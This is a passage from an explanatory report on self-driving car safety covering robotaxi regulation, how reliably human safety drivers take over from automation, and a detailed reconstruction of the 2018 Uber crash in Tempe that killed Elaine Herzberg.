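A Level 4 car must also be able to bring itself to a safe stop. Stopping avoids most crashes but blocks the road, as happened with Waymo's cars during San Francisco's power cut. The software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm the choice. The cars passed 7,000 dark signals successfully, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). One assistant for every 43 cars may be plenty on an ordinary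 day, but a city-wide fault triggers many requests at once.

Crash statistics leave out most of this harm. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without hitting anything does not appear in Waymo's comparison. Senator Markey's office wants NHTSA to make companies report such incidents, along with mileage and fleet size, which they do not have to disclose.

Waymo's remote assistants only advise the car, so a delayed video image cannot cause them to drive it into something. Motorhead found five reports of a Tesla robotaxi crashing while a remote operator was driving it. In four of these cases, the operator was driving after the car had stopped or could not proceed on its own. None of more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, describes such a crash. Five crashes are too few to calculate a rate, but they show that a human fallback can introduce a new hazard.

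### Vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals

A company can put a safety driver back in most robotaxis after removing one, but three developments in the United States in 2026 concern vehicles where this is not possible.

In June, NHTSA proposed a rule that would allow robotaxis without brake pedals. The proposal was still pending on 30 July, when the agency allowed Zoox to charge for rides in a vehicle with four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Zoox still needed state and local approval. Zoox's vehicle carries passengers, whereas Nuro's exemption in 2020 covered a slow vehicle that carried only goods.

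Tesla began Cybercab rides in Austin on 3 September, in cars without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Within hours, NHTSA opened an audit of about 1,000 of the cars, according to *Analysis-Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi service* (Roy, 2026). An exemption like the one Zoox received limits a company to 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla has said the cap will not apply to the Cybercab, so observers expected the company to certify for itself that the car meets federal standards, as US law allows. Zoox had also tried to self-certify, but withdrew its claim after an investigation.

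These decisions mostly concern equipment rules written for human drivers, and they do not establish that the automation is ready. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had offered promises without supporting data. Removing the controls also makes a later mistake harder to correct. If Waymo finds a fault on freeways, it can send its cars back there with safety drivers. Tesla's supervised Cybercabs needed a wheel and pedals so that safety drivers could take over.

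### Whether one company's record justifies removal elsewhere

Critics object that Waymo's success is weak evidence about other companies' software. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other companies, or even to Waymo in new places. Roy quotes the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, who sees no public evidence that Tesla is close to being able to safely deploy a vehicle without conventional controls across a wide range of conditions.

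Waymo replies that its results have held up as its service has spread. In a June update, Waymo (2026) reports 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over its first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. It also had no serious-injury crashes there, compared with about 1.2 expected for human drivers. The lower injury rate is convincing, but the absence of serious-injury crashes is not, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 30% of the time. The results also apply only to Waymo's software on city streets, since the same software had trouble with freeway work zones that spring.

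A new company also cannot wait for a record like Waymo's before it removes the human. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a new company would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it does better than people. Waymo did not have that evidence either when it began driving without safety drivers. In the 6.1 million miles that they supervised around Phoenix in 2019, human drivers would have had fewer than one serious crash. The company had to rely on simulation, track tests and internal review, and most of the proof came after it had removed the drivers.

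Waymo argues that waiting also leads to deaths, and cites a RAND Corporation study which found that deploying automated cars when they are only slightly better than people prevents more harm than waiting until they are nearly perfect. This argument holds only if the cars are already at least slightly better. Counting injury crashes of any severity can test this much sooner than counting only serious ones. In Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers are in 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so a million miles without one would be fairly strong evidence that a small driverless fleet was safer, provided the company published its mileage.

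## How reliably people take over

Until a company has enough evidence to remove the safety driver, it relies on that person to notice the software's mistakes and correct them in time. Researchers have timed thousands of takeovers, but mostly with ordinary drivers who heard a warning first. A safety driver usually gets no warning, so the best-known takeover times come from an easier task.

### The steps of a takeover

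A takeover has five steps, and a failure at any of them can cause a crash.

| Step | What the person must do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | See the hazard, or see the car behaving oddly | Looks at a phone, or faces the road while thinking of something else |
| Understand | Realise that the automation will not deal with it | Expects the car to brake as it normally does |
| Decide | Choose whether to brake, steer or leave the car alone | Hesitates, or swerves when braking would have been safer |
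| Act | Get hands and feet to the controls and use them | Has hands in lap and feet flat on the floor |
| Stabilise | Keep the car under control afterwards | Steers too far, or brakes too hard for the driver behind |

A takeover request, such as a beep and a message on the windscreen, alerts the person to a problem and gives them most of what they need to understand it. A Level 3 user relies on these requests, but a safety driver mostly faces silent failures, in which the automation makes an error without signalling it. The cause may be a fault or a situation the software was never designed to handle. Both look the same to the driver, because the car carries on as if the road were clear.

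Drivers can also fail after they have taken control. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models the first few seconds of a takeover. It assumes that drivers misjudge distances while they are still locating traffic, that they overreact to anything approaching quickly, and that their hands and feet lag behind their decisions.

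People who take over quickly do not always drive well afterwards. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 takeovers by 57 people in a simulator. People who were more aware of the traffic responded sooner, but how well they then drove depended more on spare capacity, meaning how far their ability exceeded what the situation demanded. A safety driver who has watched the road closely may therefore react quickly and still handle a crowded junction badly.

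### Takeover times

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, for example turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal past 10% of its travel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, reports the results of a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues. Mean takeover times in those studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

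Much of that range comes from the situation. Drivers respond faster when a crash is imminent and slower when they have to find a gap in traffic. Körber and colleagues (2016) found that young drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. When nothing was urgent, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) recorded times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The longest of these shows how long a driver may take when the request does not convey urgency, but it does not mean that someone would need 25 seconds in an emergency.

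The mean takeover time is the wrong figure to design for, because takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. Li and colleagues (2018) studied younger drivers who had been reading, and found a mean of 3.61 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed data like these, they are distributed as follows.

| Share of drivers who have responded | Time since the request |
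|---|---|
| 50% | 3.2 s |
| 59% | 3.6 s (the mean) |
| 95% | 7.0 s |
| 99% | 9.6 s |

If a car allowed these drivers only the mean takeover time, it would reach the hazard before 41% of them had touched the controls. Seven seconds, the most common time budget in experiments, would still leave one driver in 20 no time to steer or brake. Liang and colleagues compared researchers' recommended time budgets with the takeover times in the same experiments. On average, the recommended budget was six seconds longer than the takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so that the driver could assess the traffic and complete the manoeuvre.

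Drivers cannot always have that much time. At 130 km/h, a car with the minimum detection range of 150 m under UN Regulation 157 would reach an obstacle at the edge of that range in 4.2 seconds.

Takeover time also depends on how much time people are given. Wu and colleagues (2024) gave drivers 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds and recorded mean takeover times of 2.1, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.1 seconds. People given little time hurry and tend to brake or steer too sharply, while those given a very long time may take the request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a margin.

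None of these takeover times applies directly to a silent failure. They are measured from the takeover request, so they leave out the time a safety driver needs to notice and understand an error the system hasn't reported.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

The best evidence on silent failures comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), which reports three experiments with 106 drivers on a test track near Gothenburg. In two of the experiments, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit an obstacle while looking at it. Given the sample size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 19% and 39%.

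Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, describe the procedure and time each driver's response.

1. The researchers told the drivers to supervise the car at all times. They explained that it might not handle objects in the lane, and that the driver could brake or steer whenever necessary.
2. The car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h for 30 minutes. A person in the back seat stood in for the automation, so it worked almost perfectly. Drivers who looked away for too long or too often received reminders.
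3. The car came over a crest, and the driver could see a rubbish bag or an inflatable car in the lane about 11 seconds ahead. The vehicle in front then hid it again.
4. About three seconds (60 m) before the obstacle, the vehicle in front changed lanes. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

A driver travelling at 70 km/h and braking at 7 m/s² must start braking within 1.7 seconds of the obstacle reappearing to stop before reaching it. Of the 55 drivers who avoided the obstacle, six used the brake and the rest steered around it. None of the 21 drivers who crashed used the brake.

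All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. Yet a third of those who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never steered. Afterwards, 95% of them said that, despite the instructions, they had expected the car to act.

Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46. Trust mattered much more. Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust that the car would handle the obstacle, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 who reported low trust did. But the drivers rated their trust after the event, so crashing may have influenced their ratings.

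Taking over is much easier when drivers receive a request to do so. In a test-track experiment, drivers received a takeover request before the vehicle in front moved aside to reveal roadworks. All of them switched off the automation well in advance, and nobody crashed.

The 28% is not an estimate of how often safety drivers miss an error, because the researchers chose a difficult situation, the participants had no professional training, and people may be slower to intervene for a rubbish bag on a closed track than for a child on a street. The experiment does show that people who are watching the road sometimes fail to intervene, and a safety driver's training has to address that.

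### Attention over time

Supervisors also become less attentive, for two reasons. One is automation complacency, in which people monitor less because they have come to expect the automation to work. It develops over days or weeks of good performance. The other is vigilance decrement, in which people become less able to detect rare events during a single session. This can affect even someone who does not trust the machine at all.

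Norman Mackworth discovered the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during prolonged monitoring, while studying radar operators in the 1940s. Most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off for 30 to 90 minutes, according to *Underload on the Road*, a study of partially automated driving. The decline is more likely when the task demands little and the events are rare. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, which concerns air traffic controllers, cites a 15% fall in detection over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. In this state, people are easily distracted and may become drowsy (*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*).

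Supervising a good automated car meets all of these conditions. Schwall and colleagues describe Waymo's safety drivers as not navigating, planning a path or controlling the car while the automation is on. To study fatigue, researchers had 20 people supervise an automated car in a Ford simulator in the afternoon, instead of depriving them of sleep. Based on earlier studies, they expected signs of fatigue within 15 minutes (*Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability*, 2021).

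People miss rare targets much more often than common ones, even in short tasks. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Drivers of ordinary cars can also become complacent. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes ten people who drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. In the second half of the trial, they were more likely to handle a phone or other device, or take both hands off the wheel, when the car was steering than when they were driving themselves. IIHS later recalculated the results after finding errors in how its staff had coded the video. With only ten drivers, the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction agrees with other research.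 Eye-tracking studies cited in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* found that people driving hands-off glance less often at the places where hazards appear.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* notes that people's minds wander when the task is monotonous. They can lose track of the road this way even without a phone, and regaining awareness takes time that a sudden failure may not allow.

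### What professional safety drivers have achieved

Professional safety drivers respond faster than the people in most simulator studies. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, used company reports to the California DMV for September 2014 to November 2015 and found that safety drivers took control after a system failure in an average of 0.83 seconds at Google and 0.84 seconds at Mercedes-Benz. Favarò and colleagues (2019) analysed reports from four companies and found averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds.

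Similar average response times can come with different risks of a slow response. Google's times had a standard deviation of 0.53 seconds and those of Mercedes-Benz 0.90 seconds. If both sets are lognormal, one in 20 Google responses took longer than 1.8 seconds, and one in 20 Mercedes-Benz responses took longer than 2.4 seconds. At 25 mph, a car travels more than 6 m in the additional 0.6 seconds.

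These times run from the moment the car alerted the driver, so they exclude the time a driver would need to notice a failure that triggers no alert. Dixit and colleagues also found that response times rose as each company accumulated miles, which they attribute to growing trust. The correlations were weak, at 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google, so mileage accounts for less than 3% of the variation in response times.

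Google's safety drivers also took over without an alert. The company reported 69 such takeovers for safety reasons in about 424,000 miles, and its simulations suggested that 13 of them had prevented a collision, or about one every 33,000 miles. These figures, like those in Waymo's later study, include the errors that safety drivers caught but not the ones they missed, and both are needed to measure how reliable the drivers are.

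Crash reports include some of the cases in which a safety driver did not take over in time. In *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, a presentation for NHTSA, Espeland (2026) sorts 1,437 crashes of automated light vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025. In 38 of them, a vehicle with a safety driver drove forward into something, such as debris, a gate arm, a parked car or an animal. The automation was still on at impact in 21 of the 38, so the safety driver had not taken over by then. In ten others, the safety driver had deliberately switched it off before impact.

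Sideswipes suggest a different kind of failure. In ten cases, a vehicle with a safety driver struck another vehicle travelling in the same direction, and in eight of these the safety driver had deliberately taken over before the crash. Some of those drivers may have acted too late, and others may have steered into the other vehicle. Espeland makes no safety claims from these counts, and they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody has to report crashes that safety drivers prevented. The data on Tesla's robotaxi crashes with monitors aboard have the same limitation.

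### Takeovers on real roads

The largest public collection of real takeovers, ADAS-TO, comes from driver assistance. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents the dataset, which contains 16,446 clips from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the assistance switched off. The drivers recorded their trips with openpilot-based equipment, but in about two thirds of the clips the carmaker's own system was driving.

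Many of these takeovers were routine, such as a driver turning off the road or stopping at a red light. Wang and Zhou reviewed the videos and kept 6,206 events in which the car continued in its lane or behind another vehicle. In 65.6% of the cases where the driver braked or steered, the driver began before the system switched off, but the median lead was only 0.08 seconds. Pressing the brake usually switches the assistance off, so the lead partly measures how quickly each car registers the pedal.

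In 2,031 events, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. Time-to-collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 78.5% of these events, it reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. In events with braking, the average time-to-collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Measuring a takeover only up to the first touch of the pedal therefore often misses its most dangerous part.

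Time-to-collision can keep falling, though, even when the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a collision. With a gap s and a closing speed c, it starts to rise only when the car brakes harder than the vehicle ahead by more than c²/s. Half of that, c²/(2s), is enough to avoid a collision. Suppose the gap is 30 m and the car is closing at 10 m/s, which gives a time-to-collision of three seconds. If the vehicle ahead keeps a steady speed, braking at 2 m/s² avoids the collision with 5 m to spare, but the time-to-collision falls at first because raising it would take more than 3.3 m/s².

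Wang and Zhou also studied what prompts drivers to take over. They fitted a model to how drivers braked after taking over, and used it to predict how a human would have driven in the second before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted. This fits the earlier point that a supervisor often waits to see whether the car will brake.

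In a separate review of 749 safety-critical takeovers, 323 involved rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. These look like silent failures that a driver caught, although the recordings do not show which part of the system was at fault.

ADAS-TO cannot show how reliably people take over, because it contains only clips in which a driver took over. If drivers had missed one hazard in ten, or one in 1,000, the dataset could look much the same. It also cannot show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on. Many of the drivers had chosen to install openpilot equipment and volunteered their recordings, so they probably know the weaknesses of driver assistance better than most car owners.

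### When better automation makes supervision worse

Koopman and Osyk put the reliability of the automation and that of the supervisor into one formula.

harm rate = automation failure rate × chance that the supervisor fails to deal with a failure

Koopman and Osyk argue that as failures (errors that would cause harm if nobody intervened) become rarer, the supervisor becomes less likely to intervene successfully, because there is less reason to pay attention. Better automation therefore may not always make testing safer, as it would if the supervisor's chance of intervening successfully stayed the same.

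When the automation fails dangerously every few seconds, it does not belong on a public road. When it fails moderately often, the supervisor expects trouble and stays alert, so the main risks are a poor response and eventual fatigue. When failures are infrequent, the supervisor loses focus too early, which Templeton calls the "valley of danger" and Koopman the "valley of degraded supervision". When the automation is more mature, failures are so rare, and the system detects and announces so many of them, that even a rather disengaged supervisor is enough. At the highest level of maturity, the automation is believed to essentially never fail, and the supervisor is there in case that belief is wrong.

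The table applies the formula to the four regions where a company might test on public roads. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| How often the automation fails | Miles between failures | Failures the supervisor misses | Miles between harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately often | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Infrequently | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| Very infrequently | 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1,000,000 |
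| Essentially never | 10,000,000 | 1 in 2 | 20,000,000 |

As failures fall from one per 100 miles to one per 1,000, the supervisor goes from missing one failure in 10,000 to missing one in 100. Harm therefore rises tenfold, from one event per million miles to one per 100,000, even though the automation fails a tenth as often. At an average of 25 mph, the supervisor now sees a failure about once per 40-hour working week instead of every four hours. To keep harm at its earlier level, the supervisor could miss no more than one failure in 1,000.

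Koopman and Osyk's curves are hypothetical too. The evidence supports their claim that people miss a larger share of events when events are rare, but it doesn't establish that the miss rate rises fast enough to increase total harm. In Wolfe's experiment, targets became 50 times rarer and the miss rate rose about fourfold, so the total number of missed targets fell by more than 90%. But a target in one image out of 100 is still far more frequent than one failure a week, and Wolfe's participants knew they were looking for something. A company can tell whether it is in the valley only by measuring its own safety drivers' misses.

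Either way, the formula implies that before a company relaxes supervision as its software improves, it should show that the miss rate has not risen faster than the failure rate has fallen. Uber relaxed supervision as its software improved, cutting its crews from two people to one.

### Remedies

Cameras are the most common remedy. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) describes a system for safety drivers that combines driver and vehicle data into an attention score, which can trigger a warning. The system does not try to detect fatigue or drowsiness. Cameras can deal with long glances at a phone, such as those of the Uber driver in Tempe. In the Gothenburg experiments, reminders kept people's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 28% of them still crashed. Sun and colleagues also describe where drivers look and whether they hold the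 wheel as weakly related to a safe takeover.

A camera may be more useful for judging a longer stretch of driving. Tivesten and colleagues (2019) analysed the half hour before the obstacle appeared and found three patterns associated with crashing: looking at the road ahead too little, keeping the gaze fixed on its centre, and responding slowly to reminders. The first pattern applied to 70% of those who crashed. A company could use such signs to take a safety driver off duty before any failure occurs. But only 21 people crashed, so it would first need to check that the patterns predict misses in other drivers.

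The same cameras could support the opposite arrangement, in which the person drives and the automation takes over only if they become distracted. De Winter and colleagues tested versions of this idea with 91 people in a simulator. The arrangement suits private cars better than test programmes, because a company learns little about its software while a human is driving.

Shorter shifts reduce sleepiness, and Waymo has a fatigue management programme for its safety drivers (*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*). Shorter shifts do much less to counter the vigilance decrement. If most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, a driver whose shift is cut from eight hours to four will still be less vigilant for nearly all of it. Having two crew members swap seats every 20 minutes would fit the laboratory results better, but the car would have to stop three times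 an hour.

Two people in a test car may miss the same errors, because both are watching a car that usually drives well and each may count on the other. If their misses were independent and each missed one error in 100, both would miss only one in 10,000. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) compared two-person crews with individuals in a simulated flight task and found that the crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation had failed to point out. The second person in a test car also often has no controls, and has to speak before the driver can respond. The stronger arguments for a second person are that they can relieve the driver of other tasks, as described earlier, and may notice if the driver is falling asleep.

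Injected test events address the rarity of failures. Airports already insert fictional weapons into X-ray images so that screeners see threats more often. In 2007, Wolfe's group found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again. This result is encouraging, but it comes from people searching still images. In a moving car, an artificial event must be harmless if the driver misses it, which excludes the errors that matter most. A dashboard light can test whether the driver is awake, but not whether they would recognise that the car is not going to stop for a pedestrian. A closed track allows more realistic errors, but drivers expect them there.

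Even simple injected events would let the company measure a miss rate, which crash reports cannot provide. If 100 safety drivers each supervised for six hours a day and received one event an hour, the company would collect 3,000 responses in one working week. If the drivers missed none of the events, that would put the miss rate for such events below one in 1,000. The company could then track the rate as its software improved, and add supervision if it began to rise.

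## The Tempe crash: a braking limit that depended on a human

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had limited how hard its software could brake and relied on the safety driver to brake harder when needed, but the driver was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated for 20 months, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the best-documented account of a dynamics limit and a safety driver failing together.

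### The last six seconds

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Uber capped its test cars in Tempe at 45 mph, the speed limit on that road, so the cap added no safety margin. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk, on a dry road with street lighting.

| Time before impact | Speed | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | Detects Herzberg by radar and labels her a vehicle | Has just looked down |
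| 5.2 to 2.7 s | 45 mph | Switches the label between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | Labels her a bicycle, then predicts that she will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Recognises an emergency and begins to suppress braking | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
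| 0.2 s | 40 mph | Ends the suppression, sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | Disengages | Turns the wheel to the left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the safety driver braked 0.7 seconds later. The car had slowed by a few miles per hour before the impact only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The sensors first detected Herzberg when she was about 107 m away, and braking at less than 2 m/s² from then would have stopped the car before it reached her. But Uber's design did not allow for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing, and the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. It therefore kept treating her as a new object and could not predict her path towards the car's lane. Uber's braking limits mattered only because the software recognised the danger so late.

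### How the design passed emergencies to the driver

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision would require braking above 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. The software responded to an emergency in three steps.

1. It held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the safety driver could take over. It gave the driver no alert.
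2. If the hazard remained but the car could still avoid it within the two limits, the software braked as hard as they allowed.
3. If the car could no longer avoid the hazard within the limits, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to soften the impact.

The second step could seldom apply to a real hazard. An emergency by definition needed more braking than the limits allowed, and a second later the car was even closer. Unless the other road user had moved or the software had found a way around them, the car still needed to brake hard, and only the driver could make it do so.

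The 7 m/s² limit was not far below the roughly 9 m/s² that police tests found this car could average on that road. The jerk limit was much more restrictive, because it made the software take 1.4 seconds to build up to full permitted braking. From 43 mph, the car needed about 40 m to stop under both limits, compared with 21 m without them if the brakes took full effect at once. If the software recognised a stationary hazard between 21 and 40 m away, the car was physically able to stop in time, but the software's limits prevented it.

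Uber's safety drivers were supposed to cover that gap. A driver who started to react when the car was 40 m from the hazard had to be braking fully within one second to stop in time. That is less than the 1.5-second reaction time assumed earlier and about as long as the suppression lasted, so a driver could do better than the software only by acting before it did.

Uber told investigators that it suppressed braking because it feared that false alarms would trigger extreme manoeuvres. That concern was reasonable. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these rear-end collisions followed sudden braking, but a car that often braked hard for false alarms would probably have had more of them.

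The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might be reasonable on technical grounds, but objected to combining it with the rule against braking merely to make a crash less severe. Concern about false alarms does little to justify that rule, because the rule applied after the software had spent a second checking and still found a collision ahead.

The missing alert probably made less difference than it seems to. If Uber's driver had been alerted 1.2 seconds before impact and had braked fully 0.83 seconds later, the average response time at Google, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 36 mph. The result would have been almost the same if the software had braked fully as soon as the suppression ended. An alert would have been far more useful several seconds earlier, when the software was repeatedly changing its classification of what it had detected.

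### Volvo's emergency braking

The Volvo had its own forward-collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. They worked when a person drove the car but switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because Volvo had not designed the brake module to choose between competing commands.

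After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 versions of Herzberg's path that varied her walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did not react, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

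The warning alone might have prevented the crash. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 m away, so a driver who looked up and braked fully within 1.4 seconds could have stopped.

Volvo had an interest in a good result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that Herzberg walked in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also travelling at around 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo designed the system to respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the encounter on a closed course with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard 2017 XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. An ordinary XC90 with a distracted driver would therefore probably have protected Herzberg better than the test car did.

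### What faster braking or a lower speed would have changed

The calculations below estimate the effect of each limit by assuming that the software had braked as soon as it recognised the emergency, when Herzberg was about 22 m ahead. They keep that recognition distance fixed and treat her as standing still in the car's path.

| Speed at recognition | Braking limit | Jerk limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
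| 43 mph | 7 m/s² | 5 m/s³ | Hits her at about 35 mph |
| 43 mph | 7 m/s² | 20 m/s³ | Hits her at about 24 mph |
| 43 mph | 7 m/s² | None | Hits her at about 18 mph |
| 43 mph | 9 m/s² | 20 m/s³ | Hits her at about 16 mph |
| 43 mph | 9 m/s² | None | Stops after about 21 m |
| 25 mph | 7 m/s² | 5 m/s³ | Stops after about 16 m |

Removing the one-second suppression while keeping both limits would have achieved little, mainly because of the jerk limit. At 5 m/s³, the car would have reached Herzberg after 1.2 seconds, before its braking had built up to 7 m/s², so raising the braking limit alone would have made no difference. The 20 m/s³ jerk limit that Uber later adopted would have cut the impact speed by another 11 mph. On the two injury curves used earlier, that would have reduced Herzberg's risk of death from 14% to 3% (Rosén and Sander) or from 42% to 10% (Hussain and colleagues). Those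 curves describe pedestrians in general and may understate the danger from a heavy SUV.

The 25 mph cap does better than any of the looser braking limits that real brakes could achieve, since no brake takes full effect instantly. It also removes the suppression of braking, because at that speed the car could have stopped for Herzberg within Uber's limits. The software would not have classed the situation as an emergency and could have braked at once.

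At a lower speed, the recognition distance would have changed. If the car had been traveling at 25 mph from the point where its radar first detected Herzberg, it would have reached her path about four seconds later, and she would probably have walked clear. That would have been luck, because a pedestrian who set off a few seconds later could have been in the slower car's path. Keeping the recognition distance fixed excludes from the comparison both this luck and any improvement in the software's recognition at lower speed, which nobody has measured.

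### The safety driver and her supervision

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had worked for Uber since June 2017 and had completed a three-week training programme. The training included closed-course exercises in which motorised dummies stood in for pedestrians, some crossing where they should not. Uber told its drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake pedal. Vasquez had supervised the car on this 11-mile loop 73 times since her training, and Uber's fleet had driven the loop about 50,000 times.

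During the final trip, Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue one lap before the crash. In the three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no such use, and her account had been streaming a television show since 9:16 p.m.

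The safety driver started the stream a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade during the trip. She deliberately broke Uber's ban on phones. Still, the NTSB regards such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

Uber could have discovered this behaviour, because every test car had a camera facing the driver. Supervisors seldom watched the recordings, usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and she had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

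Vasquez was also alone. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that made recording easier, gave both jobs to the driver and used the spare staff to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a second lookout and gave the remaining person more to do, including occasionally glancing at the tablet. A colleague in the passenger seat would almost certainly have noticed the television show, even if a second person would not have caught more of the software's errors.

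### Whether an attentive driver would have avoided the crash

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact. The car came out of a gentle curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was about 74 m away and entering the lane next to the car's. According to the investigators, a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment could have stopped in time.

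That estimate may be too strict. It appears to subtract the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time remaining, but a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed in that time. The car needed about 21 m to stop, so it could have travelled another 53 m before braking, which takes 2.7 seconds.

Marc Green, who has worked as an expert witness, disputes in *Death By Uber Part 2* that a normal driver would have seen Herzberg in time. In the Tempe police's reconstruction, an officer in the car could see a colleague dressed like Herzberg from 637 feet away. The police reduced this to 143 feet, or 2.2 seconds of travel, mainly because an ordinary driver does not know that a pedestrian is coming. Green points out that when the car was 637 feet away, Herzberg would not have been where the police put their test pedestrian. He applies the same reductions to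 350 feet, a distance from the NTSB's report, and gets 79 feet, which would leave almost no time to react before braking.

The substitution is doubtful because 350 feet was the distance between the car and Herzberg when the radar first detected her, not an NTSB measurement of the limit of visibility. Investigators found that the line of sight was already clear.

Green's better argument is that, from the driver's seat, a pedestrian approaching from the side stays at a nearly constant angle, small and dimly lit, until the last half to three quarters of a second before impact. If Herzberg became noticeable only then, no driver could have braked in time. But the car's forward cameras recorded her about two seconds before impact, even though their footage looked much darker than the street did to investigators. A driver who noticed her then and braked fully after 1.25 seconds, the slowest reaction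 the police considered, would have hit her at about 23 mph. A one-second reaction would have reduced that to 13 mph.

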